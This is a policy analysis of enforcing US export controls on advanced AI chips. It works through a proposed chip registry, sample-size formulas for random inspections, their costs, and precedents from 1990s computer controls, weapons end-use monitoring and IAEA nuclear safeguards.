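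Courts may strike down part of the new rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over such services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore considers it unclear whether BIS has the power to impose the whole rule.

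A duty to report resales has a stronger legal basis, because the 2018 Act explicitly covers reexports and in-country transfers. If BIS may require a licence for a resale, it can presumably require a report instead. The legal basis is weaker for events that are not transfers, such as a move within the same country, a repair or the destruction of a chip. BIS could make reporting these events a condition of the licence or exemption, and require the seller to put the same condition in its contract with the buyer. According to Katten, suppliers that ship without a licence already have to tell recipients in writing that certain later changes of use need BIS's permission, so a way to pass on such duties already exists.

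A registry can work even if smugglers don't report their smuggling. If a data centre sends its chips to China and files nothing, it remains their registered holder, and BIS can ask to see them. If the data centre can't show them, BIS has grounds to bar it from buying more, without having to prove where the chips went.

This threat is weaker against a shell company, which may have closed by the time BIS asks. BIS would then have the defunct company's name and a list of missing identifiers. It could give the list to manufacturers and repair shops, and ask the seller how it vetted the customer. If one of the chips later appeared in a Chinese company's documents, as happened in Shanghai, BIS would know the same day which sale it came from.

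## How many inspections would be enough with a registry?

With a registry, BIS could pick chips at random and ask their owners to produce them. Under favourable assumptions, a few hundred tests would be enough to reveal large-scale smuggling among a million chips. The number of tests needed rises quickly if smugglers smuggle fewer chips or the records contain many errors.

### Why a random sample needs a list

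To draw a random sample, BIS needs a complete list of the chips, called a sampling frame. The shipment records that BIS searches today are a poor frame because they leave out many servers sent directly from Taiwan to Southeast Asia. A chip missing from the list can't be selected, no matter how large the sample is.

BIS also has to choose from the list and not from the server room, where an officer can pick only chips that are there.

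### The formula

CNAS's 2023 proposal includes a short formula for the number of inspections, with four quantities:

- S is the number of controlled chips on the list.
- N is the smallest number of diverted chips that BIS wants to be able to detect.
- p is the probability of finding at least one diverted chip if N chips have been diverted.
- n is the number of chips that BIS has to inspect.

If BIS picks one chip at random, the probability that it is a diverted one is N/S, and the probability that it isn't is 1 − N/S. The probability that n chips in a row are all where they should be is (1 − N/S) multiplied by itself n times. BIS wants this to be no more than 1 − p:

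(1 − N/S)^n = 1 − p

Taking natural logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives the formula:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

CNAS assumed a stock of 1 million chips, 10,000 of them diverted, and a 90 percent chance of finding at least one diverted chip. This gives ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or about 229 inspections. CNAS wanted that level of confidence for every six-month period, so it doubled the figure to about 460 a year, or roughly one chip in 2,000. If the stock were 10 million chips and the number diverted were still 10,000, BIS would need about 2,300 inspections every six months.

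The number of inspections, n, depends almost entirely on the ratio of S to N. For a 90 percent chance of detection, n is about 2.3 times S/N, so BIS needs ten times as many inspections if the stock is ten times larger or if it wants to detect the diversion of a tenth as many chips.

This explains why the original registry proposal had a much higher figure. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) estimated that BIS would need 5,000 inspections a year for more than 90 percent confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. It did not show the calculation. The formula gives about 4,600 a year for 10,000 diverted chips in a stock of 10 million, or 1,000 in a stock of 1 million.

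### What 90 percent confidence means

The 90 percent is the chance that the inspections would find at least one missing chip if 10,000 were missing. If all 229 chips turn out to be in place, the probability of large-scale smuggling is not necessarily 10 percent, because it also depends on how likely BIS had reason to think such smuggling was before the inspections.

Suppose BIS initially put the chance that 10,000 chips were missing at 50 percent. A clean sample should lower that estimate to about 9 percent. If BIS had started at 90 percent, the same sample should lower its estimate only to about 47 percent, and BIS would be wise to run the test again.

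Repeating the test helps because a diverted chip usually stays missing. If the same 10,000 chips remain absent for two years, the probability that four rounds of 229 inspections all miss them is about one in 10,000.

Smaller smugglers would be less likely to be caught. In the Johor example, the data centre had sent 512 chips to China. At 229 inspections per million chips, BIS would have an 11 percent chance of selecting at least one of the 512 in a given round, and a 37 percent chance over two years. Many smugglers would accept that risk for one order, but a company that hopes to keep buying American chips for years might not.

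### How many controlled chips are abroad now?

CNAS's figure of 1 million chips dates from October 2023. Nobody seems to have published a current count, but figures from the research organisation Epoch AI allow a rough estimate.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for the rest of the world. Epoch AI also cites Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. If 18 percent of those went to the rest of the world, about 1.3 million were there at the time, not counting older models or other companies' chips.

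This is crude because a share of computing capacity is not the same as a share of chips. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the capacity, partly because it relies on weaker chips, as 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Other countries' shares of chips and capacity could also differ.

A second estimate is higher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's capacity at the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. That implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, 18 percent of which is 3.6 million. The number of physical chips is probably lower, since one newer chip does the work of several H100s, but companies have also bought more chips since that estimate.

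A working estimate of 3 million controlled chips outside the United States and China therefore seems reasonable for late 2026, though 1.5 million or 5 million would not be surprising. If N stays at 10,000, BIS would need about 690 inspections every six months for 3 million chips, 340 for 1.5 million and 1,150 for 5 million.

Lawful sales to China could increase the number of inspections needed. Between December 2025 and May 2026, chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips there and BIS approved 879,868, according to congressional data in Mathur (2026), *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Approved chips may not be delivered, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the licensed chips. If all the approved chips did arrive, BIS would need about 890 inspections per round instead of 690, some of them in China.

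### How much smuggling should the sample detect?

CNAS chose 10,000 chips because training a leading general-purpose AI model takes thousands or tens of thousands. The number of inspections changes enormously with a different N:

| Diverted chips to detect | 1 million on the list | 3 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23,000 | 69,000 | 230,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,300 | 6,900 | 23,000 |
| 10,000 | 229 | 690 | 2,300 |
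| 100,000 | 22 | 68 | 229 |

The top row matters because some dangerous uses need few chips. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), by the same researchers, told BIS that specialised models for tasks such as writing code or predicting protein sequences could be trained on tens to hundreds of controlled chips. It called keeping so few chips out of China a "highly difficult problem for enforcement". Random inspection wouldn't solve this problem, because BIS couldn't come close to carrying out 69,000 inspections every six months.

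The threshold should also fall over time. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes sampling chips to find out, from data stored on them, whether they took part in a large training run. It points out that inspectors need more samples as chips become more powerful and algorithms more efficient, because a developer can train an equally capable model with fewer chips. The same applies to checks for smuggling. If a project that needs 10,000 chips today needed only 2,500 in a few years, and the stock abroad had doubled to 6 million, BIS would need about 5,500 inspections per round instead of 690.

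BIS could deal with part of this by choosing chips in proportion to their processing performance, which the registry would record. A new chip that does the work of four old ones would then be four times as likely to be chosen as an old one. BIS would still have to lower N to account for better algorithms.

Recent smuggling has been far above CNAS's threshold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 280,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2025, with a 90 percent range of 110,000 to 751,000. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird had estimated that the 2025 figure would be 5,500, with an upper limit of 200,000, even if Chinese buyers set out to smuggle on a large scale.

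If smugglers divert 140,000 chips in six months from a stock of 3 million, about 50 random inspections would give BIS a 90 percent chance of detecting at least one diversion. BIS hardly needs a sample to learn that smuggling exists, so a larger sample would be better used to estimate how many chips are diverted. In a sample of 690, BIS would expect to find about 32 chips missing, and could conclude that between roughly 90,000 and 190,000 had been diverted overall.

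That range would be much narrower than Epoch AI's, which depends on a guess about how much smuggling remains undiscovered. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all chip smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A random sample would replace this assumption with data, at least for chips in the registry.

Most individual smugglers would still be hard to find this way. Epoch AI lists twelve cases of alleged diversion, and only the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases clearly exceed 10,000 chips. Together they account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips on the list. These numbers are uncertain. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 GPUs, and Nvidia located about 86,000. The Megaspeed figure is the difference, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips reached China.

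### When an inspection misses a diverted chip

CNAS's formula assumes that an inspection always exposes a diverted chip. If inspections expose only half of the diverted chips they check, BIS in effect has only 5,000 chips to find among the million, and the number of inspections needed rises from 229 to about 460.

More inspections can make up for random errors, such as a tired officer misreading a serial number, but not for a trick that works every time, such as putting the right labels on dummy servers. BIS would therefore gain more by reading identifiers from running chips than by doubling the number of visits.

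### Where the missing chips are

The formula gives the same answer whether the 10,000 missing chips come from two sites or two hundred, but the number of sites makes a large difference to officers who have to travel.

Suppose a million chips are spread evenly over 200 data centres, with 5,000 in each. In one case, two of the data centres don't exist, so all 10,000 of their chips are missing. In another, every data centre has sold 1 percent of its chips to China. In a third, ten data centres have each sold a fifth of theirs.

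| Who has diverted the 10,000 chips | Tests for about a 90 percent chance of finding one | Sites to visit |
|---|---|---|
| Two fictitious data centres | One chip at each site | 137 |
| Ten data centres, 1,000 chips each | Ten chips at each site | About 50 |
| All 200 data centres, 50 chips each | About 230 chips at one site | 1 |

If BIS picks 229 chips at random from the whole list, they will be spread across about 137 of the 200 data centres. Doing this twice a year would take about 270 visits, which is close to a full year's work for two export control officers. Testing 230 chips at one data centre would take far less travel but would almost certainly miss the fictitious ones.

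Actual smugglers probably fall between these extremes. Grunewald and Aird expected that a front company posing as a cloud provider would divert about 80 percent of its chips and keep the rest for show. If it kept too few, customer complaints, low electricity use or a lack of repairs could give it away. An officer who visits such a company and picks three identifiers from the registry has a 99 percent chance of choosing at least one missing chip. In the Johor data centre, where about a quarter of the chips are missing, nine identifiers would be enough for a 90 percent chance.

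So BIS should visit many sites, giving large ones a higher chance of selection, and test about ten chips at each. Testing hundreds of chips at one site would gain it little unless it already suspects that the operator is selling off a few at a time.

### Errors in the registry

Even honest owners will make mistakes in their reports. If 1 percent of the honest records are wrong, a stock of 1 million chips with 10,000 diverted will have about 9,900 innocent errors. A sample of 229 chips would turn up two or three diverted chips and two or three innocent errors.

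A single mismatch would then provide almost no evidence of smuggling, because even without smuggling there would be a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. BIS would have to investigate each mismatch, or test about 1,200 chips to tell reliably whether the mismatch rate was 1 percent or 2 percent.

Innocent mismatches become a bigger problem as the stock of chips grows. If 10,000 chips were diverted out of 3 million, BIS would find about three innocent mismatches for every diverted chip. If the same number were diverted out of 10 million, it would find about ten. Better records would help more than further inspections.

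Testing several chips at each site also helps, because innocent errors are usually scattered, while diverted chips are often concentrated. If BIS tests ten chips at an honest site with 1 percent errors, it has about a one in 230 chance of finding two or more mismatches. At the Johor data centre, it would find two or more about three times in four. BIS could email the owner to ask for an explanation of a single mismatch, and send an officer back with a longer list if there are two or more. This rule works less well if an honest owner forgot to report a whole batch of repairs, but the repair company should be able to confirm them.

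Grunewald and Aird add that inspections would improve the records. Without them, exporters and resellers would have little reason to report sales accurately, apart from wanting to obey the law. An owner who knows BIS may ask to inspect any chip on the list has a strong reason to keep the list up to date.

### Random or targeted selection?

BIS's specialists already try to choose suspicious shipments to inspect, and they could keep doing this with a registry. CNAS recommends inspecting risky buyers more often than trusted ones. This makes sense because a visit to a new trading company in Johor is much more likely to find a problem than a visit to one of Microsoft's data centres.

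Trade statistics can help decide where to inspect. Juniewicz shows in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. That gap would be a good reason to inspect more chips in Malaysia than in Germany, although it doesn't identify any company and honest differences in record-keeping could explain some of it.

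Smugglers can weaken targeting by learning what attracts attention. Suppose that a tenth of the million chips belong to buyers BIS considers risky, that 8,000 of the 10,000 diverted chips come from those buyers, and that BIS has 229 inspections to use. Smugglers may later work out BIS's criteria and move all their business to buyers who look safe.

| How BIS chooses | Diverted chips found at first | Found after smugglers adapt |
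|---|---|---|
| All at random | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| All from risky buyers | 18.3 | 0 |
| Half at random, half from risky buyers | 10.3 | 1.1 |

These figures are averages. If BIS spent all its inspections on risky buyers, it would find eight times as many diverted chips as with a purely random sample, until the smugglers moved to other buyers. It would then find none and might think diversion had stopped. If it chose half of its inspections at random, it would still have a 68 percent chance of finding at least one diverted chip in each round after the smugglers moved, and about a 90 percent chance over two rounds.

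A mix of targeted and random inspections is therefore the best choice. Targeted inspections catch more smugglers per visit, and random ones ensure that any buyer could be inspected. BIS could give trusted companies a low chance of selection, but it should not be zero. The five largest American cloud companies own an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so smugglers who found a corrupt manager in one of them could have access to a very large number of chips. The charges against an Nvidia manager in Taiwan suggest that smugglers can find help even inside a well-known company.

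The random half would also give BIS a baseline, which it now lacks, for judging how well its specialists choose chips to inspect. If 8 percent of the chips they choose are missing, compared with 1 percent of those chosen at random, the specialists find missing chips at eight times the rate of random selection. BIS would have to record the two sets of results separately to make this comparison.

### What would it cost?

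CNAS estimated in 2023 that 500 inspections a year would cost about $10.9 million, and 5,000 about $11.8 million. The cost hardly changes because most of it is salaries:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 33 staff at $300,000 each, including overheads | $9.9 million |
| Cameras and scanners | $0.12 million |
| 100 spare chips, replaced every five years | $0.8 million |
| 500 inspections at $200 each | $0.1 million |

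Three of the staff would work in a central office, and one would work in each of 30 commercial offices abroad. CNAS designed this organisation to handle up to 30,000 inspections a year. If each inspection cost $200, running it at full capacity would cost nearly $17 million. That is more than the $10–12 million CNAS gives for the programme, but still modest.

At 500 inspections a year, each inspection would cost almost $22,000, including salaries. Hiring 30 new staff abroad would be hard to justify if each inspected only about 17 chips a year. CNAS also describes a pilot that looks like a better start. It would cost less than $1 million, and BIS would set up the registry and use some of its existing visits to inspect randomly chosen chips. Schneider and colleagues had estimated that 5,000 inspections would cost less than $5 million a year, but they did not publish a breakdown.

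These figures exclude most of the cost to companies. Grunewald and Aird expect each exporter to need about one full-time employee for reporting and inspections, a small expense for a company the size of Nvidia but a noticeable one for a minor distributor.

### Can owners post their chips?

Under the CNAS proposal, an inspection would cost only $200 because owners would mail the selected chip to a commercial office. Staff would spend less than ten minutes inspecting it and return it within a day or two, and BIS could lend the owner a spare in the meantime. The distance between sites would hardly matter, so BIS could test chips from 137 sites without traveling to each one.

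CNAS argues that data centres could fit inspections into their normal repairs. It estimates that 5 percent of chips fail each year, so an owner of 2,000 chips already replaces about 100 annually, and an inspection would add one more.

The method is secure only if BIS sets a deadline too short for a chip in China to be brought back in time. CNAS assumes that bringing one back would be too difficult or too easy to detect. This seems optimistic for a chip that fits in a suitcase, since there are direct flights from southern China to Southeast Asia. A smuggler would only need to fetch the chip BIS had asked for. Someone who had sold the chips to a stranger would probably fail, but a company with a cooperative partner in China might succeed.

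A chip sent by post also proves less than a visit. It shows that the owner could get hold of the chip, and perhaps which city it came from, but not that the data centre exists or that the other chips are there.

The larger problem is that CNAS had a single removable GPU in mind, which it expected to cost $50 to ship. Nvidia now sells many of its chips in rack-sized systems, such as the 72-GPU Gigabyte system that turned up in Shanghai. The GPUs in these systems share boards with other processors, in liquid-cooled trays. The owner would have to drain and remove a tray with four GPUs, worth about $200,000 at $50,000 per chip, and entrust it to a courier. The rest of the rack might have to stop or run at reduced capacity. Most owners would object, and some trays would come back damaged.

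Posting could still suit smaller buyers with GPUs on ordinary plug-in cards. For rack-sized systems, an officer would do better to visit the site and read the identifiers while the machines are running. One rack would yield 72 identifiers in a few minutes, but they would not count as 72 independent tests, since smugglers normally move a whole rack at a time. If all the chips on the list were in such racks, counting racks instead of chips would divide both S and N by 72 and leave their ratio unchanged, so BIS would need to test 690 racks to reach the same confidence as with 690 separate chips.

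## What have earlier registries of controlled goods achieved?

No country has tried a full registry of AI chips, but governments have long kept records of other controlled goods and sent inspectors to check the goods against them. The closest precedents are US controls on fast computers in the late 1990s, US monitoring of weapons supplied to foreign armies, and international inspections of nuclear material.

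### Fast computers in the 1990s

In 1996 the US government stopped requiring licences for most sales of high-performance computers to civilian buyers abroad. Exporters had to judge for themselves whether a customer was military. The following year, several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without a licence, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (1999).

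Congress responded with a law covering 50 countries known as tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second; a modern phone is much faster than 2,000) to a civilian buyer there. Other departments then had ten days to object, and if one did, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery, with or without a licence.

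In its guidelines, Commerce told the visiting officials to find out the computer's serial number, location and use, whether anyone had upgraded it, and who had remote access to it. The published descriptions of today's end-use checks don't mention serial numbers.

Exporters shipped 390 of these computers in the first year, to November 1998. GAO gives the number that Commerce had verified, from which the last column follows:

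| Destination | Computers exported | Verified | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 14 other countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| All | 390 | 104 | 27% |

China accounts for most of the shortfall. It refused visits to the 105 computers that arrived before its June 1998 arrangement with Commerce. Another 82 arrived later but lacked the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement required, because Commerce had not yet told exporters to obtain one. Commerce fixed this for shipments after February 1999 but considered it futile to ask for visits to the earlier computers.

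Outside China, Commerce had verified 103 of 199 computers. The law set no deadline, and Commerce had planned or requested visits to 89 more, so the checks were delayed but still under way. Commerce relied partly on two-agent teams that travelled for two or three weeks at a time, and these teams made five trips in fiscal year 1998.

Commerce reported that all 104 completed checks were favorable. This left out a check that had found a distributor might have sold two computers to a military user, because Commerce opened an investigation and counted the check as unfinished. Including those two computers, about 2 percent of the computers checked had a serious problem. A chip registry could produce equally flattering figures if BIS left difficult cases open and reported only closed ones.

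The notifications worked better than the visits. Between February 1998 and March 1999, exporters submitted 938, and the reviewing departments objected to 101. Of the resulting licence applications, Commerce approved 16, denied six and returned 79 without a decision, which also blocked the sale. Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had already received computers without a licence under the old rules. Commerce pointed out that this was only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. GAO agreed that the proportion was small but saw it as a sign that the notifications were identifying suspect buyers. The notifications required no travel, but they couldn't show where the earlier computers were.

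### How the computer rules faded

Commerce warned GAO that the visits were taking agents away from investigations and would soon become impossible because computers were getting faster and cheaper. It could not name any other check it had dropped as a result, or say when the workload would become unmanageable. But it was right that the workload would tend to grow, because a fixed speed threshold covers more ordinary computers every year.

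Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, told a Senate committee on GAO's behalf that the government had raised the notification threshold to 6,500 MTOPS in January 2000 and planned to raise it to 12,500 that August. The government argued that slower computers had become too widely available to control. Johnson accepted that they were spreading, but found that the government had no measurable definition of "widely available". Some of the computers that no longer required notification were fast enough for military work such as designing submarine sensors.

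The July 1999 decision to raise the threshold did not change the visit requirement, so Commerce still had to inspect computers for which it no longer thought notification necessary. The notifications ended on 20 March 2001, according to BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*.

One part of the system survives in section 743.2 of the EAR. As of March 2026, an exporter who sends a sufficiently powerful computer to a tier 3 country must report it to BIS by the end of the following month. The report gives the licence number, the end user's address and a contact person, the carrier, the waybill number, and the computer's model, serial number and performance. For China, it also gives the end-user certificate number. Exporters must also report parts that make an already exported computer faster, so a buyer can't avoid the requirement by importing a modest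 machine and upgrading it later.

These reports are close to the initial record a chip registry would need, and they go to the Office of Enforcement Analysis, which also chooses the end-use checks. But the owner doesn't have to report later moving, selling or scrapping the computer, so the updates a registry would need are missing. BIS also still requires exporters to send the reports by courier, which is poorly suited to supplying a database.

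### Weapons with serial numbers

The Defense Department keeps a fuller registry for certain weapons that the United States supplies to other governments. The programme, called enhanced end-use monitoring, covers items that contain sensitive technology, are easy to divert or would be dangerous in the wrong hands. These include Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, Javelin anti-tank missiles and night vision devices.

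The US armed service that supplies a weapon reports its serial number to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which runs the database. A US military office in the receiving country then has to find every item and check its serial number within 90 days of arrival, and again every year.

That was impossible in Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The US embassy in Kyiv closed while thousands of these weapons were arriving, and many went to the front within days. According to the Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024), American staff started counting weapons at transit hubs in a neighbouring country in July 2022. In December 2022 the department changed its rules to let Ukrainian forces do some of the counting, but they had only ten barcode scanners, none of them at the front.

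The auditors sampled 174 items added to the database between October 2022 and February 2023. American staff had counted 27 percent of them at the hubs and another 9 percent in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces had counted 42 percent, and nobody had counted the remaining 22 percent.

The database marks an item as late if nobody has counted it within 90 days of its entry or within a year of the last count. The share of late items in Ukraine fell quickly:

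| Date | Items late for inventory |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2023 | 87% |
| 2 June 2023 | 60% |
| 12 July 2023 | 56% |
| 31 May 2024 | 12% |

In June 2023 the late items were worth about $1 billion, out of $1.7 billion for all monitored weapons in Ukraine. The evaluation did not examine whether anyone had diverted weapons, so the 60 percent reflects gaps in what the Defense Department knew and is not an estimate of how much was stolen or missing.

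### Why the Ukrainian figures improved

Most of the improvement came from the Ukrainian army's own reports, according to DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024). Ukrainian forces sent inventories every quarter. American staff compared these with the database and located weapons that nobody had counted, as well as others that were in Ukraine but not in the database.

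The reports also listed weapons that soldiers had fired or lost. American staff moved these to an inactive list, where they no longer counted as late. This was reasonable in a war, since a fired missile can't be inspected, but it means that part of the fall from 60 to 12 percent came from closing records on the recipient's word. If a chip registry did the same, a data centre that had sold its chips to China could hide the sale by reporting them lost.

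Some of the closed records were wrong. Ukrainian forces had reported 421 items as lost, destroyed or expended, but later found them in their own stores. These mistakes seem to have been honest, and the auditors could identify them only because the database had kept the serial numbers. This is another reason for a chip registry to keep the identifiers of scrapped chips.

Getting serial numbers from the suppliers also took effort. In the first evaluation, the database had no entry for 83 percent of the 174 sampled items until after they had gone to Ukraine. Officials at the Air Force office responsible for one type of missile hadn't known they were supposed to send the numbers. In the follow-up's new sample, 97 percent of the items that came directly from the United States were in the database within 45 days, and most of those within a week. The Defense Department achieved this mainly by coordinating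 its own offices better, without putting more inspectors in Ukraine.

### Where the weapons records failed

The records were much worse when a third country gave Ukraine weapons that it had originally received from the United States. Such transfers are the closest equivalent to a chip resale. The third country needs the State Department's written consent, so the US government should know about the transfer. But the auditors found no inventory data for 52 of 175 sampled items, or 30 percent. Of the 50 Stinger missiles in the sample, only one had a record of an initial count.

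The State Department handled the approvals, while the Defense Department owned the database. The State Department had once sent its approvals to the Defense Department, but stopped because they introduced errors into the database. The auditors also interviewed the US military offices in 13 donor countries, and only two of the offices consistently heard about actual shipments.

In one case, the database listed a group of Stinger missiles and launchers as being in Ukraine because the State Department had approved their transfer. The database had no inventory information for 99 percent of them. In May 2024, a US official in the donor country said he believed the weapons had never left. If he was right, an inspector who trusted the database would have wrongly suspected a large theft.

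BIS could avoid some of this because it would both approve resales and keep the registry. But it should record each approval and delivery separately. If a company in Singapore gets permission to sell 500 chips to a company in Jakarta, the Singapore company should remain responsible for them until the buyer confirms they have arrived.

Records can also get worse again. Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) reports that the Defense Department had records for only 44 percent of the monitored weapons in Israel in November 2024, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza. Investigators blamed staff shortages and changed conditions in the country. Israel is a close ally and the monitoring rules were already in place, so good relations and written procedures are not enough without enough staff to do the counting.

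### How nuclear accounting works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and research to weapons. It bases its verification on governments' declarations, according to an IAEA guide for national authorities. Plant operators keep detailed accounts, governments report to the IAEA, and inspectors test whether the reports are true.

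The accounts work like those of a warehouse. For each plant or part of a plant, the operator calculates how much material there should be and compares it with what is there:

unexplained difference = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of material, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should have 1,020 kg left. If the operator measures 1,017 kg, the unexplained difference is 3 kg. Inspectors check the operator's measurements by taking their own. They use the same kind of sampling calculation that CNAS proposes for chips to select containers from the operator's list, then measure the contents.

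A difference of 3 kg may mean nothing, because no one can measure tons of powder and liquid exactly. But measurement errors can hide a serious theft. If a large plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and could measure it to within 1 percent, the error could be as large as 80 kg, and the IAEA regards about 8 kg as enough for a bomb.

The same sum is much easier for chips. In the Johor example, it is (1,600 + 512 − 0) − 1,600 = 512, the number of missing chips. Chips aren't lost to evaporation or left as residue in pipes, so any difference comes from a mistake in the records or the count, or from a missing chip.

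The IAEA also has to look for material that a government never declared. Nuclear Engineering International describes the task as verifying that governments' declarations are both correct and complete. Completeness is the harder of the two to verify for uranium, which a country can mine and process in secret. It should be easier to verify for chips, since a few designers know how many they have sold and smugglers can't secretly make advanced Nvidia chips themselves.

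### What happens when the IAEA can't complete its work

The IAEA sets goals for how much material its inspectors need to verify and how often they need to visit. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, explains that a missed goal is not in itself evidence of diversion. The agency's staff confirm the result, look for the reasons and ask the government to correct the problem. BIS's unverified rating is roughly similar, but BIS has often neglected the follow-up.

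The IAEA also has a useful rule for countries it knows too little about, which is not to report them as compliant just because it has found nothing wrong. Countries with little or no nuclear material can sign a simplified agreement that spares them most of the reporting and inspections. In 2005 the agency's board decided that the original version, written in 1974, was a weakness in the system. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 15 countries still had the old version, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them.

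A chip registry will face the same question if it exempts small buyers, as CNAS suggested. BIS should publish an estimate of how many chips the exemption covers and say that it cannot vouch for them. If the estimate grew from 20,000 to 200,000 in a year, BIS would have reason to suspect that smugglers were splitting their orders to qualify for the exemption.

### How chips compare

The three systems differ from a chip registry in ways that affect how much inspection it would need:

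| | Fast computers | Monitored weapons | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 390 exported in the first year | Thousands in Ukraine | More than 1,300 sites | Perhaps 3 million outside the US and China |
| Mobility | A server or larger machine | Many are portable | Usually in heavy containers, and radioactive | One fits in a hand |
| Resale | Possible through distributors | Only with US consent | Reported by governments | Needs no permission in many countries |
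| Consent to visits | Sought for each visit | Part of the agreement with the government | Part of a treaty with the government | Sought for each visit |
| One missing item | Could help design a weapon | Could bring down an aircraft | May be a large part of a bomb | Makes almost no difference |

The last row is the most encouraging one for BIS. A chip is comparable in price to a Stinger missile, which the auditors in Ukraine valued at $48,882. But the Defense Department has good reason to look for every missile, because a terrorist can shoot down an airliner with just one. A company can't train a leading AI model with one smuggled chip, so BIS only needs to know whether thousands are missing, and it can find that out from a sample.

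There are also too many chips to visit each one, so inspectors can realistically check only a sample. When Congress required Commerce to visit every fast computer, there were only a few hundred a year, and Commerce visited about a quarter of them in the first year. A law requiring BIS to visit every chip, or even every data centre, would probably fall similarly short.

Under such a law, officials would also tend to make the easiest visits first. In 1998 the unvisited computers were mostly in China, one of the countries Congress was most worried about. A random sample prevents this only if BIS completes the checks it selects. Suppose BIS selected 690 chips out of 3 million, enough for a 90 percent chance of detecting the diversion of 10,000, but completed only 27 percent of the checks. Its chance would fall to about 46 percent, even if the diverted chips were spread evenly between places it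 could and couldn't visit. If smugglers operated only in places that refused visits, the completed checks would not detect any of the diverted chips.

BIS should therefore publish how many of the selected chips it saw, how many it found missing, and how many it failed to check. Replacing a chip in a country where checks are difficult with one in a country where they are easy would bias the sample.

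### Who answers for a missing item?

The Defense Department and the IAEA deal with governments that have agreed in advance to inspections. Those governments expect to need more weapons or nuclear fuel, and they can order an army unit or a power company to cooperate. Ukraine had an especially strong reason to help count the weapons, because it depended on further American deliveries.

BIS usually deals with a private company, which may be newly formed. Self-reporting is less reliable when the company can earn millions by lying. BIS could not cut the share of unexplained chips from 60 to 12 percent just by asking owners where their chips are, but self-reporting would still be a useful first step because it gives inspectors a specific claim to check.

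BIS could improve its checks by getting consent before delivery, as the weapons programme does. A country accepts that programme's inspection terms as part of the deal under which it receives the weapons, so the supplier can still refuse to deliver if the country won't agree. BIS could require buyers to agree to visits, including the reading of identifiers from running chips, as a condition of every licence and exemption. A buyer could still break the promise, and its government could still block the visit, but a company that never intended to let anyone in would have to lie at the start.

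### Keeping track between visits

The IAEA partly addresses the problem of goods that move after the inspector leaves by putting numbered seals on containers and important equipment and installing cameras at some sites. If a seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors can usually rely on the earlier measurement. They verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, according to an IAEA publication, or about 100 for each of the agency's core group of about 275 inspectors.

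Seals would work well on chips in storage, because a company that claims to be keeping 500 servers in a warehouse until its building is ready has no reason to open the boxes. An officer could test a few servers, seal all the boxes and return six months later to check the seals. This would have made the scheme alleged in New York harder to carry out, if the officer tested the servers before sealing them and could recognise a copied seal.

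Seals would be less practical on working servers. At the 5 percent failure rate that CNAS estimated, a rack of 72 chips would need three or four repairs a year. Each repair would break the seal, and BIS could not send an officer from Singapore every time. The owner would have to open the rack and explain afterwards, so a broken seal would soon be weak evidence of tampering.

The IAEA also visits more often where a government could turn the material into a weapon quickly. It checks fresh plutonium about once a month but can usually wait a year to check low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing. By that standard, chips would need very frequent visits, since a smuggler can fly them to China and have them running within days. But a stolen chip becomes useful gradually, over months or years of computing, whereas a single theft of plutonium may be enough for a weapon. A yearly visit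 would come too late to recover smuggled chips, but it could still prevent the next delivery by leading BIS to cut off the dishonest buyer.

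## Can remote location checks replace visits?

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. BIS cannot revisit every site each month to catch this, but it could run a remote test every week because sending a message to a chip costs almost nothing.

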